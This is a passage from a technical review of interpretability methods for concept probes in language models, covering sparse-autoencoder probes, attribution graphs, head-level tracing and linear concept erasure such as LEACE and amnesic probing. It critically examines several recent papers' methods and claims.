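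To see why SAE probes transferred badly, researchers asked a language model which of a probe's eight features were irrelevant to the task, and removed those. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change in texts had lowered it. Irrelevant features were therefore not the main cause. The relevant features also failed on the changed texts, as the "living room" feature did in French.

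An earlier report found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum activation across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% with last-token SAE probes. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens, through learned attention pooling, so most of the advantage came from comparing against last-token baselines.

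The features did help diagnose problems in datasets. One feature distinguished texts by ChatGPT from texts by people with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space, which is a serious confound for a score read at the last token. Another feature, which responded to ungrammatical text, helped identify sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical in a dataset. The researchers could also find both problems with logistic regression, by looking at the tokens or sentences with extreme scores. The practical advantage of SAE features is that many of them already have descriptions.

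An SAE probe also has no single concept direction, because the direction it reads depends on which features are active. If the probe gives feature i the weight βᵢ, its score is Σ βᵢfᵢ. For active features, fᵢ = eᵢ·h + cᵢ, so the score equals (Σ βᵢeᵢ)·h plus a constant, with the sum taken over active features only.

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses decoder directions dᵢ to convert SAE probes into one fixed vector, Σ βᵢdᵢ. It warns that this vector may be unreliable if the SAE reconstructs the concept poorly. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder vectors are filters and the decoder directions are closer to patterns. Reading the hidden state with Σ βᵢdᵢ therefore won't generally reproduce the SAE probe's scores.

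### Denoised concept vectors

An SAE can also be used to clean the hidden states before anyone computes a direction from them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, kept the k features whose average activations differed most between the classes and set the others to 0. They rebuilt each hidden state from these features, added the original reconstruction error back, and computed a new probe or mean difference. For the mean difference, this amounts to

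Δμ_clean = Σ_(i in top k) Δfᵢdᵢ + Δε

The method therefore removes many small feature differences but leaves any noise in the error untouched.

They tested the vectors by steering Llama-3.1-8B on six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts per concept. They measured success as the increase in the share of replies that showed the desired behaviour. The table gives the average increase over the six concepts.

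| Vector | Original | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Denoising lowered the linear probe's average at all four values of k. It raised the mean-difference vector's average at three of them, by at most 3.7 points, which is modest evidence that some of the discarded differences were noise. The paper reports that denoising generally helped, but it compares the original vector with the best of the four values of k for each concept. Choosing the best of four results favours denoising because the results are noisy. With 50 prompts, one reply changes a result by two percentage points.

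### Concept Component Analysis

SAEs rest on the assumption that hidden states are sums of sparse features, without saying what an activation of 20 should mean. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from a theory of what next-word prediction teaches a model. They treat concepts as hidden variables zᵢ that generate both the text x and the next word, and show that under certain conditions

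h ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists log p(zᵢ | x), the log-probability of each value of each concept given the text, and A is a fixed matrix. If a direction w can isolate log p(true | x) − log p(false | x), the concept score has a clear meaning as the log-odds of truth.

The result assumes that the text almost completely determines the concepts and that the output vectors vary enough to span the hidden space. These are strong assumptions, and the result, like Park and colleagues' theory, covers only the last layer.

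Liu and colleagues train a network much like an SAE to recover the log-probabilities, with two main changes. They replace the encoder's ReLU with a normalisation step, and they apply the sparsity penalty to approximate exponentials of the activations. The second change follows from the theory, because a log-probability of 0 means that the concept is present with probability 1, whereas an activation of 0 in an SAE means that the feature is absent.

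They compared the learned components with linear classifiers for 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' word pairs. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the average correlation was about 0.70–0.80 for their best version and 0.60–0.70 for SAEs. This comparison may favour their method, because the reference scores are linear in the hidden state, whereas SAE activations pass through a ReLU. With 4 to 128 training examples on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, their components often gave higher AUROCs than SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On the eight datasets with changed test texts, the components did better in nearly every setting.

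### SHAP attributions for SAE features

SHAP is a general method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. For a linear probe on SAE features, it assigns feature j the amount βⱼ(fⱼ − f̄ⱼ), where βⱼ is the feature's trained weight and f̄ⱼ is its average activation in a background sample. This is the baseline-relative contribution from the worked example, with βⱼ in place of the alignment.

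Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether these amounts predict the effect of changing a feature in the model. They trained probes on film-review sentiment using 32,768 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small at the last token. Then they raised the activation of one feature at a time and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

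Across 116 features, the size of a feature's average SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect, but the signed average had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effect. The probe's plain weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP and two related methods had correlations of 0.42–0.80 with one another but at most 0.28 with the size of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the features the model uses.

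The result for direction may be due more to averaging than to SHAP. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is βⱼ times the difference between its average activation in 2,000 evaluation sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so they should differ only by chance, and the sign of the average SHAP value is close to random. SHAP values for single sentences avoid this problem and predicted direction better than the averages did.

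In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences that differed in one known way. When they appended a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. But the appended word was always next to the last token, where they read the features, while a deleted word could be far from it. This difference in position may explain part of the result.

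These attributions explain the probe's score exactly, so the weak correlations mostly reflect a gap between what determines that score and what affects the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds a similar gap. For the features it selected, the effect attributable to steering was a few percent of the probe's coefficient, and the two sometimes had opposite signs.

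### When the score is in the error

In the worked example, the error contributed 0.7 of a score of 6.2, but with a real SAE it could contribute much more. In the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used, the reconstruction had an average cosine of 0.89 with the hidden state, and the error had about 21% of the hidden state's squared length. If h has length 10 and w has length 1, ε has a length of about 4.6, and the error term could be anything from −4.6 to 4.6, depending on the angle between w and ε. A good average reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features account for a particular score.

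*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that a linear function of the hidden state h can predict a large part of the error ε. If ε ≈ Bh for some matrix B, then w·ε ≈ (Bᵀw)·h, which is another linear score and may separate the classes. Some of this predictable error seems to come from features the SAE has not learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text alone. On that text, these SAEs left smaller errors with less linear structure than the general-purpose SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection.

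Lost information may also be one reason SAE probes do worse than ordinary ones, since they use only the feature activations, not ε. In line with this, Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with more active features per token, while the total number of features mattered little.

One can check how much the SAE's reconstruction error ε matters for a given score by computing w·ĥ and w·ε separately on held-out texts and comparing their AUROCs with that of w·h. The ratio w·Δε / w·Δμ gives the share of the gap between the class averages that comes from the error. If that share is large, a list of the top features leaves out much of what separates the classes, and an SAE trained on texts closer to the concept may explain the score better.

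## Tracing a score back through earlier layers

SAE features split a score within one layer, but they don't show how the earlier layers produced it. The score can be traced back through the residual stream, where w·h is the sum of one contribution from the embedding and one from each block. An attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads, which run in parallel and attend to different earlier tokens. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes a whole transformer as an embedding plus one term for every head and feed-forward block.

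### Direct contributions of heads and blocks

Imagine a model with two layers and two heads in each. We read a truth score at the closing full stop of "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." and of the same sentence with "Poland". The terms might be:

| Component | "Japan" | "Poland" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the full stop | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
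| Layer 1, feed-forward block | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward block | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| **Score** | **6.2** | **2.2** | **4.0** |

Most of the gap between the two sentences comes from the last feed-forward block. But each number in the table counts only what a component adds directly to h, and leaves out its indirect effects through later components. For example, head 2 of layer 1 might bring the names of the city and the country to the full stop, where the last block might compare them. Removing that head could then lower the score by far more than 1.5, because the block's contribution of 4.0 would also shrink.

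It also leaves out normalisation. Each block reads a copy of the hidden state rescaled to a standard size, so a component that lengthens the hidden state shrinks all the others in that copy. This doesn't affect the sum for w·h, but if the probe reads the rescaled copy, one has to divide every term by a factor that depends on all the components.

We can split a head's contribution further by the token it came from. At the final token, a head's output is Σ αⱼWvⱼ, where αⱼ is its attention weight on token j, vⱼ is a vector computed from the hidden state at that token, and W is a fixed matrix. Its contribution to the score is Σ αⱼ(w·Wvⱼ). If head 2 of layer 1 has a weight of 0.6 on "Japan", where w·Wv is 2, and 0.3 on "Tokyo", where w·Wv is 1, these tokens supply 1.2 and 0.3 of the head's total contribution of 1.5. In deeper layers, the hidden state at "Japan" may already contain information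 about "Tokyo", so a large share for one token doesn't mean that token alone was responsible.

### Which heads and words a relation probe depends on

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, applied both splits to probes for relations such as "child" or "crosses" (as a bridge crosses a river). They gave four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters a text with two names blanked out, followed by the completed text, cut off where the model would produce the second name. At that point, they recorded what each head added to the residual stream and trained a linear probe on it to tell five relations apart, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracies across the four models.

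| Input to the probe | Five examples per relation | One example per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contribution of each head | 89.7–91.1% | 37.6–42.8% |
| Full attention state, not split by head | 75.1–86.8% | 58.6–65.9% |
| Each head's contribution from the first name only | 64.6–65.3% | 28.4–29.5% |

The order of the first two rows reverses when there is only one example per relation, probably because of how the inputs were selected. For each relation, the selection method kept the 3,000 values that best ranked that relation's examples above the others. With one example per relation, a random value ranks the right one first a fifth of the time. With five per relation, it ranks the right five above the other 20 only about once in 53,000 times. Splitting by head creates many more values to choose from, so many more rank the examples correctly by chance.

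The method for tracing a prediction subtracts a weighted average of the other relations' weights from the predicted relation's weights, then multiplies the result by the recorded values. Adding up the products for one head gives its HeadScore, and splitting them by source token gives a TokenScore for each token. In one text about a bridge, words such as "crosses" and "bridge" had the highest TokenScores.

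A harder version of the task had 16 relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, F1 ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". Precision was higher for relations where a few heads supplied most of the HeadScore. These relations also tended to have fewer possible answers. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 88 objects for "constellation" and 576,931 for "part of". Popovič and Färber acknowledge that they can't separate the possible explanations for the difference in precision.

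They also checked whether the probes relied on telltale words. The correlation between a token's TokenScore and how characteristic the word was of the predicted relation was only about 0.1, and 5–8% of the errors fitted a lexical shortcut. They conclude that the probes do not rely mainly on such words. The evidence is fairly weak, because they used just five texts per relation to judge which words were characteristic. If "spans" never occurred in those five, it would not count as a cue for "crosses". Almost half of the positive TokenScore still fell on characteristic words.

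The paper states that these attributions explain the probe's decision, not the model's own computation. This caveat matters even more here than for an ordinary concept score, because this probe can weight each head's output differently, while a probe on h applies the same w to all of them. Later layers receive only the sum of these outputs, in which two heads' outputs may cancel.

### Following influence through feed-forward blocks

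Direct contributions stop at the components that write to h. Going further back means asking what made those components write what they did, and here the feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle because they are non-linear. A transcoder replaces such a block with sparse features:

FF(x) ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b

The formula resembles that of an SAE, but the activations fᵢ are computed from the block's input x, while the directions dᵢ add up to the block's output. Each feature therefore represents a step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace paths between features. If the transcoders made no errors, each feature's attribution would equal the sum of the attributions of everything that feeds into it.

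Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version of the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder alone only roughly reproduces the original model. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, and the input to every feature is now a sum of terms from earlier features, embeddings and errors. These terms are the edges of an attribution graph.

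For example, suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and contributes 6 to the input of feature B, while everything else contributes −1. B's activation is then 5. If each unit of A adds 0.5 to the concept score directly and each unit of B adds 2, the score is 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 2 = 12. A's share is 2 in the direct split. Tracing through B adds 6 × 2 = 12 to A's share, for a total of 14, and B's other inputs contribute the remaining −2.

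Deleting A lowers the score by 12, not 14, because B's input falls to −1 and the ReLU sets B's activation to 0 instead of letting it go negative. An attribution is therefore a prediction of a deletion's effect, and it has to be checked by experiment.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows which information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so tracing also ends wherever the transcoder fails. Ameisen and colleagues caution that their substitute model may use different mechanisms from the original even where the outputs agree. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose true workings were known. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but left out the intermediate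 steps.

### The concept score as the target

Attribution graphs usually trace what raised the logit of a particular next token, but a model can detect a concept that has little to do with that token. For example, if a prompt quotes an insult from a harassment report and ends with "The platform", the next word might be "removed". A graph for "removed" may not show how the model detected the insult.

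Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, therefore build the graph for the concept score w·h. A logit is also a dot product, so they only have to replace the token's output vector with w and start tracing at the probe's layer. They call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution.

Earlier work had also traced targets other than a logit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traced the activation of a single SAE feature, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traced a linear classifier on biographies. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had already studied that kind of classifier, which predicts a person's profession, and found influential features for medicine and academia, but also some that detected "he" or women's names. Tracing a probe can thus expose a confound, such as gender, without a new dataset.

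Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The truthfulness texts came from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The toxicity texts were toxic sentences paired with cleaned-up versions. For reasoning, they compared questions that need several facts with questions that need only one. At every layer, they computed a mean-difference vector from the last-token activations of up to 5,000 texts per class and scaled it to length 1.

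To choose a layer, they looked for the one where the average score of positive texts rises most from the layer before, because the most accurate layer may only retain what the model computed much earlier. They call this layer the belief point. In practice, they also required the accuracy there to be close to its peak.

| Concept | Gemma: belief point | Gemma: accuracy | Llama: belief point | Llama: accuracy |
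|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Layer 22 | 90.0% | Layer 14 | 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Layer 21 | 80.1% | Layer 15 | 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Layer 15 | 87.6% | Layer 9 | 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | Layer 14 | 88.2% | Layer 1 | 55.2% |

The definition of "belief point" doesn't justify the name. For truthfulness in Llama, the belief point is a layer where the probe barely beats guessing. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, which can raise a raw score even if the classes are no better separated. The negative texts' scores could also rise by the same amount. A sharp rise in the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations, would be a safer sign that a layer adds information about the concept.

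Palit and colleagues measured the accuracies with a covariance-corrected version of w, but traced the uncorrected mean difference. That correction had a large effect in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, so the score in the graph may separate true from false much less well than the 88.2% accuracy suggests.

### Slurs, superlatives and place names

Two features from the first layer had the most influence on Gemma's toxicity score. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence, the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half of the prompts. Across 100 prompts, a regression using only which features were present predicted how far the score would be from the classification threshold. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks peaked at 0.86.

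Palit and colleagues argue that pairing each toxic sentence with a cleaned-up version prevents the probe from relying on topical keywords. Pairing holds the topic constant, but cleaning up a sentence usually means removing the offensive words, so the two versions differ in exactly those words. The features suggest that the toxicity score depends heavily on these words. The features' early layer may partly reflect the transcoder's tendency to skip intermediate steps, although a model could also easily recognise a slur in its first layer.

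The features for sentiment were less helpful. One responded to positive superlatives, but also to the same words in proper names. Another was present in 87 of 100 film reviews and equally active in positive and negative ones, so it seems to mark the kind of text rather than the opinion. At the belief point, the features' presence explained only 8% of the variance in the score. A list of features captures negation and irony poorly, perhaps because both depend on the whole sentence.

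One of the influential features for truthfulness responded to place names. Palit and colleagues describe it as a detector of falsehood because it lowered the predicted score, and they suggest that it is sensitive to mismatches such as "The capital of France is Berlin". But a feature that responds to any place name can't by itself detect a mismatch, since place names occur in true sentences too. The reasoning probe also seems to respond to the form of the question. A feature that appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the others responded to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual".

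Some of the labels are uncertain. The paper describes one truthfulness feature as responding to factual claims in the style of news reports, but elsewhere as responding to names of cities. It also links a single feature to film reviews in the sentiment analysis and to slurs in the toxicity analysis. Anyone using such a list to audit a probe should look at the texts that activate each feature and not rely on its label.

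### Deleting probe-only and logit-only features

To test the graphs, Palit and colleagues took 50 prompts per concept and built two graphs for each prompt, one for the concept score and one for the next token's logit. They sorted the features into those that appeared only in the score graph, only in the logit graph, or in both. Then they deleted each group and recorded the new score and how often the most likely next token changed. The table gives the results for Gemma, with the share of changed tokens in brackets.

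| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features deleted | Logit-only features deleted | Shared features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, deleting about 190 probe-only features removed 60% of the score without changing any tokens. Deleting about 350 logit-only features changed the token every time but had almost no effect on the score. For truthfulness, deleting the probe-only features removed 29% of the score and changed a quarter of the tokens, while deleting the shared features removed 93% of the score.

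The reasoning scores were negative on every test prompt, even though positive scores are supposed to indicate reasoning. Deleting the probe-only features moved the scores towards zero, which Palit and colleagues count as weakening the signal.

In Llama, deleting the logit-only features always changed the token for all four concepts, and deleting the probe-only features never did. The effects on the scores were less consistent. For toxicity, the score fell from 0.43 to −0.10 without the probe-only features, which is a large change on Llama's smaller scale, but rose to 0.67 without the shared ones. For sentiment, it went from −0.47 to 2.40, which is about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a move towards zero. For truthfulness, the probe-only group had only about 11 features and deleting them had almost no effect, probably because the probe was 55% accurate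 and there was little to delete.

### Separate circuits for knowing and saying

Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing a concept and saying something depend on distinct circuits. The table shows what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, where one injury impairs speech but not vision and another does the reverse. A patient's injury comes before the tests, but here the method selected the probe-only features because they had a large attributed effect on the score and no comparable effect on the logit. Deleting them lowers the score and has little effect on the token, which mainly confirms that the attributions were accurate. This is a useful check because deletion can disagree with attribution, but it is a much smaller claim than that the circuits are distinct.

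The same procedure could probably produce a double dissociation between any two targets that don't depend on the same features, such as the logits of two unrelated words. Testing such pairs would show whether the concept score's separation from the output is unusual. Another useful control would be to delete the same number of randomly chosen active features, because removing 350 features might change the next token regardless of what they represent.

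The order of the layers may also explain part of the result. The truthfulness score comes from layer 14 of Gemma's 26, so if the logit graphs include features from later layers, deleting those features cannot change the score.

Between 46% and 60% of the features in Gemma's probe graphs were also in the logit graphs, so the group sizes don't suggest two separate circuits either. For toxicity, about 166 shared features lowered the score by 66.0, while the 190 probe-only features lowered it by 61.2. For truthfulness, the shared features had about three times the effect of the probe-only features.

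Two circuits that overlap little may still do the same job. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each achieved 100% accuracy on their own but shared only 96 connections. Removing only the first set reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 93% of the second set remained. Their search penalised overlap and looked for sets whose removal would break the task, so the result shows that such sets exist but not how typical they are.

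The experiment also measured "saying" in a narrow sense. The most likely next token can stay the same while its probability drops a lot, and the next token after a toxic sentence may have nothing to do with toxicity. A more direct test would be to ask the model whether the sentence is toxic and see whether deleting the probe-only features changes its answer.

Palit and colleagues describe adjusting the four concept directions by Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its components along the previous ones. Afterwards, no two directions had a cosine above 0.069 in absolute value, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the model itself keeps the concepts orthogonal. But the procedure makes any set of independent directions orthogonal. For example, it turns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8, into (1, 0) and (0, 0.6), whose cosine is 0. Only the cosines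 before the adjustment could be evidence about the model. Even then, small values would be unremarkable, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used the shape of attribution graphs to distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. Palit and colleagues tried a similar approach to predict how accurate a probe would be at a given layer. They described each graph by 35 properties, such as its density and how much a few features dominate it, and averaged these over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. They then used a regression based on decision trees to predict the probe's accuracy from these averages.

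In Gemma, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's number. In the more accurate layers, a few features tended to dominate, with stronger activations and more connections between them. The pattern was clear for toxicity, but for truthfulness only graph density differed significantly.

This task may be easier than it looks because neighbouring layers are similar. From the middle layers on, the graphs of adjacent layers shared about 90% of their features, and their probes presumably had similar accuracies. The cross-validation held out single combinations of concept and layer, so the regression could often estimate the accuracy at layer 12, for example, from layers 11 and 13 of the same concept. Holding out a whole concept prevents this, and the correlation in Gemma was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and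 reasoning. In Llama, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 depending on the concept.

Llama's overall correlation was 0.81, but much of it came from differences between concepts. After Palit and colleagues subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. Llama has only 16 layers, and its accuracy for sentiment and truthfulness hardly varied between them, so there was little variation to predict.

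They suggest that the shape of a graph could indicate, without a probe, how well a model has learned a concept. But each graph starts from a probe's direction, which is computed from labelled texts. Setting some of those texts aside and measuring the probe's accuracy on them takes far less computation than building 100 graphs for every layer.

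## Removing what the probe reads

If a model's later layers depend on the information behind a concept score, deleting that information from the hidden state should change the model's behaviour. Palit and colleagues deleted the features that produce a score. Projection removal acts on the hidden state h directly and subtracts its component along the concept direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The score w·h′ is then 0 for every text. The model continues its computation from h′, and the researcher compares its answers with the original ones.

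A large change suggests that the model needed the information, and no change suggests that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the projection deleted the information itself and not just one way of reading it. Training a new probe on the altered states h′ tests this assumption.

### Removing the discriminant or the mean difference

The assumption can fail even for the best possible linear probe. In the two-coordinate example with Δμ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]], the discriminant (1, −1.6) has an AUROC of 0.88. Removing it leaves only the component along the perpendicular direction, (1.6, 1). The class averages along that direction differ by 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, and the variance within each class is 1.6² × 4 + 2 × 1.6 × 1.6 + 1 = 16.36. A refitted probe therefore has an AUROC of

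Φ(3.2 / √(2 × 16.36)) = Φ(0.56) ≈ 0.71

The old probe now gives every text the same score, but the average states of the two classes still differ by (1.44, 0.90). Deleting a filter such as the discriminant can therefore leave much of the class difference in place.

Removing Δμ instead sets x₁ to 0 and leaves x₂, which has the same average in both classes. Since both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, they become identical, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can beat chance. Removing Δμ therefore erases the concept better than removing the probe's direction does, even though Δμ is worse at reading the concept, with an AUROC of 0.76.

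### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved a general version of this result. For any set of labelled hidden states, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as the logistic loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean.

Suppose first that the class means are equal. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class depends only on the class mean, so it is the same for every class. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average prediction, so always guessing that one value does at least as well as the predictor.

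If the means of two classes differ by a nonzero vector Δμ, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w at the best constant guess is proportional to Δμ. A small step along Δμ therefore lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not optimal.

For a yes-or-no concept, removing the single direction Δμ is enough to equalise the means. For a concept with k classes, at most k − 1 directions are needed. But projection removal can also delete other information that lies along Δμ. Belrose and colleagues derived the eraser that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. For two classes, it reduces to

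h′ = h − [(w·h − w·m) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ

Here w is the discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ and m is the average of all hidden states. The eraser measures the concept with the filter w and subtracts it along the pattern Δμ.

In the example, LEACE subtracts x₁ − 1.6x₂ from x₁, apart from a constant, so x₁ becomes 1.6x₂. If x₂ is the length of a review, x₁ still contains information about length, which projection removal would delete. With classes of equal size, the average squared change is 2.44 for LEACE and 5 for setting x₁ to its overall mean. A smaller edit makes it less likely that damage to unrelated information explains a change in behaviour.

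### What equal means leave behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this guarantee for image embeddings. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe trained and tested on those same data has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so refitting a probe to check the erasure requires separate texts.

A score can still help distinguish the classes when their means are equal. Suppose four texts contain the concept and score 1, 1, 1 and −3, while every text without it scores 0. Both classes average 0, but if each text with the concept is paired with each text without it, the text with the concept scores higher in three quarters of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A non-linear probe that checks whether the score differs from 0 would separate the classes perfectly.

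Information can also survive erasure within subgroups. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings of chest X-rays to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with one diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the erased embeddings could still be used to predict who had a chest tube. The erasure had seemed to work overall, because an attacker who used the erased embeddings did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone. Similarly, an eraser could equalise the overall means of true and false sentences while leaving truth readable within the affirmative sentences.

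### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made removal a general test of whether a model uses a property. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an older language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a property by training a linear classifier for it, projecting out the directions the classifier uses, and repeating both steps on what remains. It stops when a new classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

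As a control, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows results for inputs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy on these inputs was 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
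| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% (11%) | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The results for phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to need at that layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the loss in word accuracy, though six is a small sample. We can learn little from the result for grammatical relations, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states was nearly as harmful.

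The kind of error can help show what a removal deleted. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed coarse part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". We would expect such errors from a model that has lost information about which part of speech belongs in the sentence.

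INLP deletes far more dimensions than the theorem requires. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP had deleted 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. Removal did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The INLP result may largely reflect the loss of information other than part of speech, because INLP deleted so many dimensions.

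### How later layers restore a concept

Even complete linear erasure at one layer may not stop later layers from recovering the information. If the erasure changes only the final token's state, later attention blocks can copy the information again from earlier tokens. This is plausible for sentiment, which Tigges and colleagues found at commas and full stops as well as at the words that express it. A later feed-forward block could also turn a non-linear trace of the concept back into a linear one.

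Elazar and colleagues observed such a recovery when they removed the coarse part of speech at one layer of BERT and trained new probes at the layers after it. With the words visible, the new probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual if the removal was at any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate if it was at a later layer. They had altered all the ordinary tokens, so the information must have come back from non-linear traces or from BERT's special marker tokens, which they left unchanged.

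Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. The erasers have to be fitted in layer order, because each erasure changes the hidden states that reach the next layer. When the team scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA-7B, the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 (lower is better). Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between the entries of h raised it to 3.24, so a researcher using that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

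Applying LEACE at every layer may still damage more than the information it is meant to remove. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than predicting tokens from their overall frequencies, which gives a loss of 2.66 bits. The 12-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. A model without part-of-speech information could still have used those frequencies, so the scrubbing must have disrupted something else.

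### Refitting after one deletion

Many studies delete only the probe's direction and don't check what remains. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) checked this in small models trained on formal tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In another task, it reports how deeply the current bracket is nested, and in a third, it combines a sequence of permutations.

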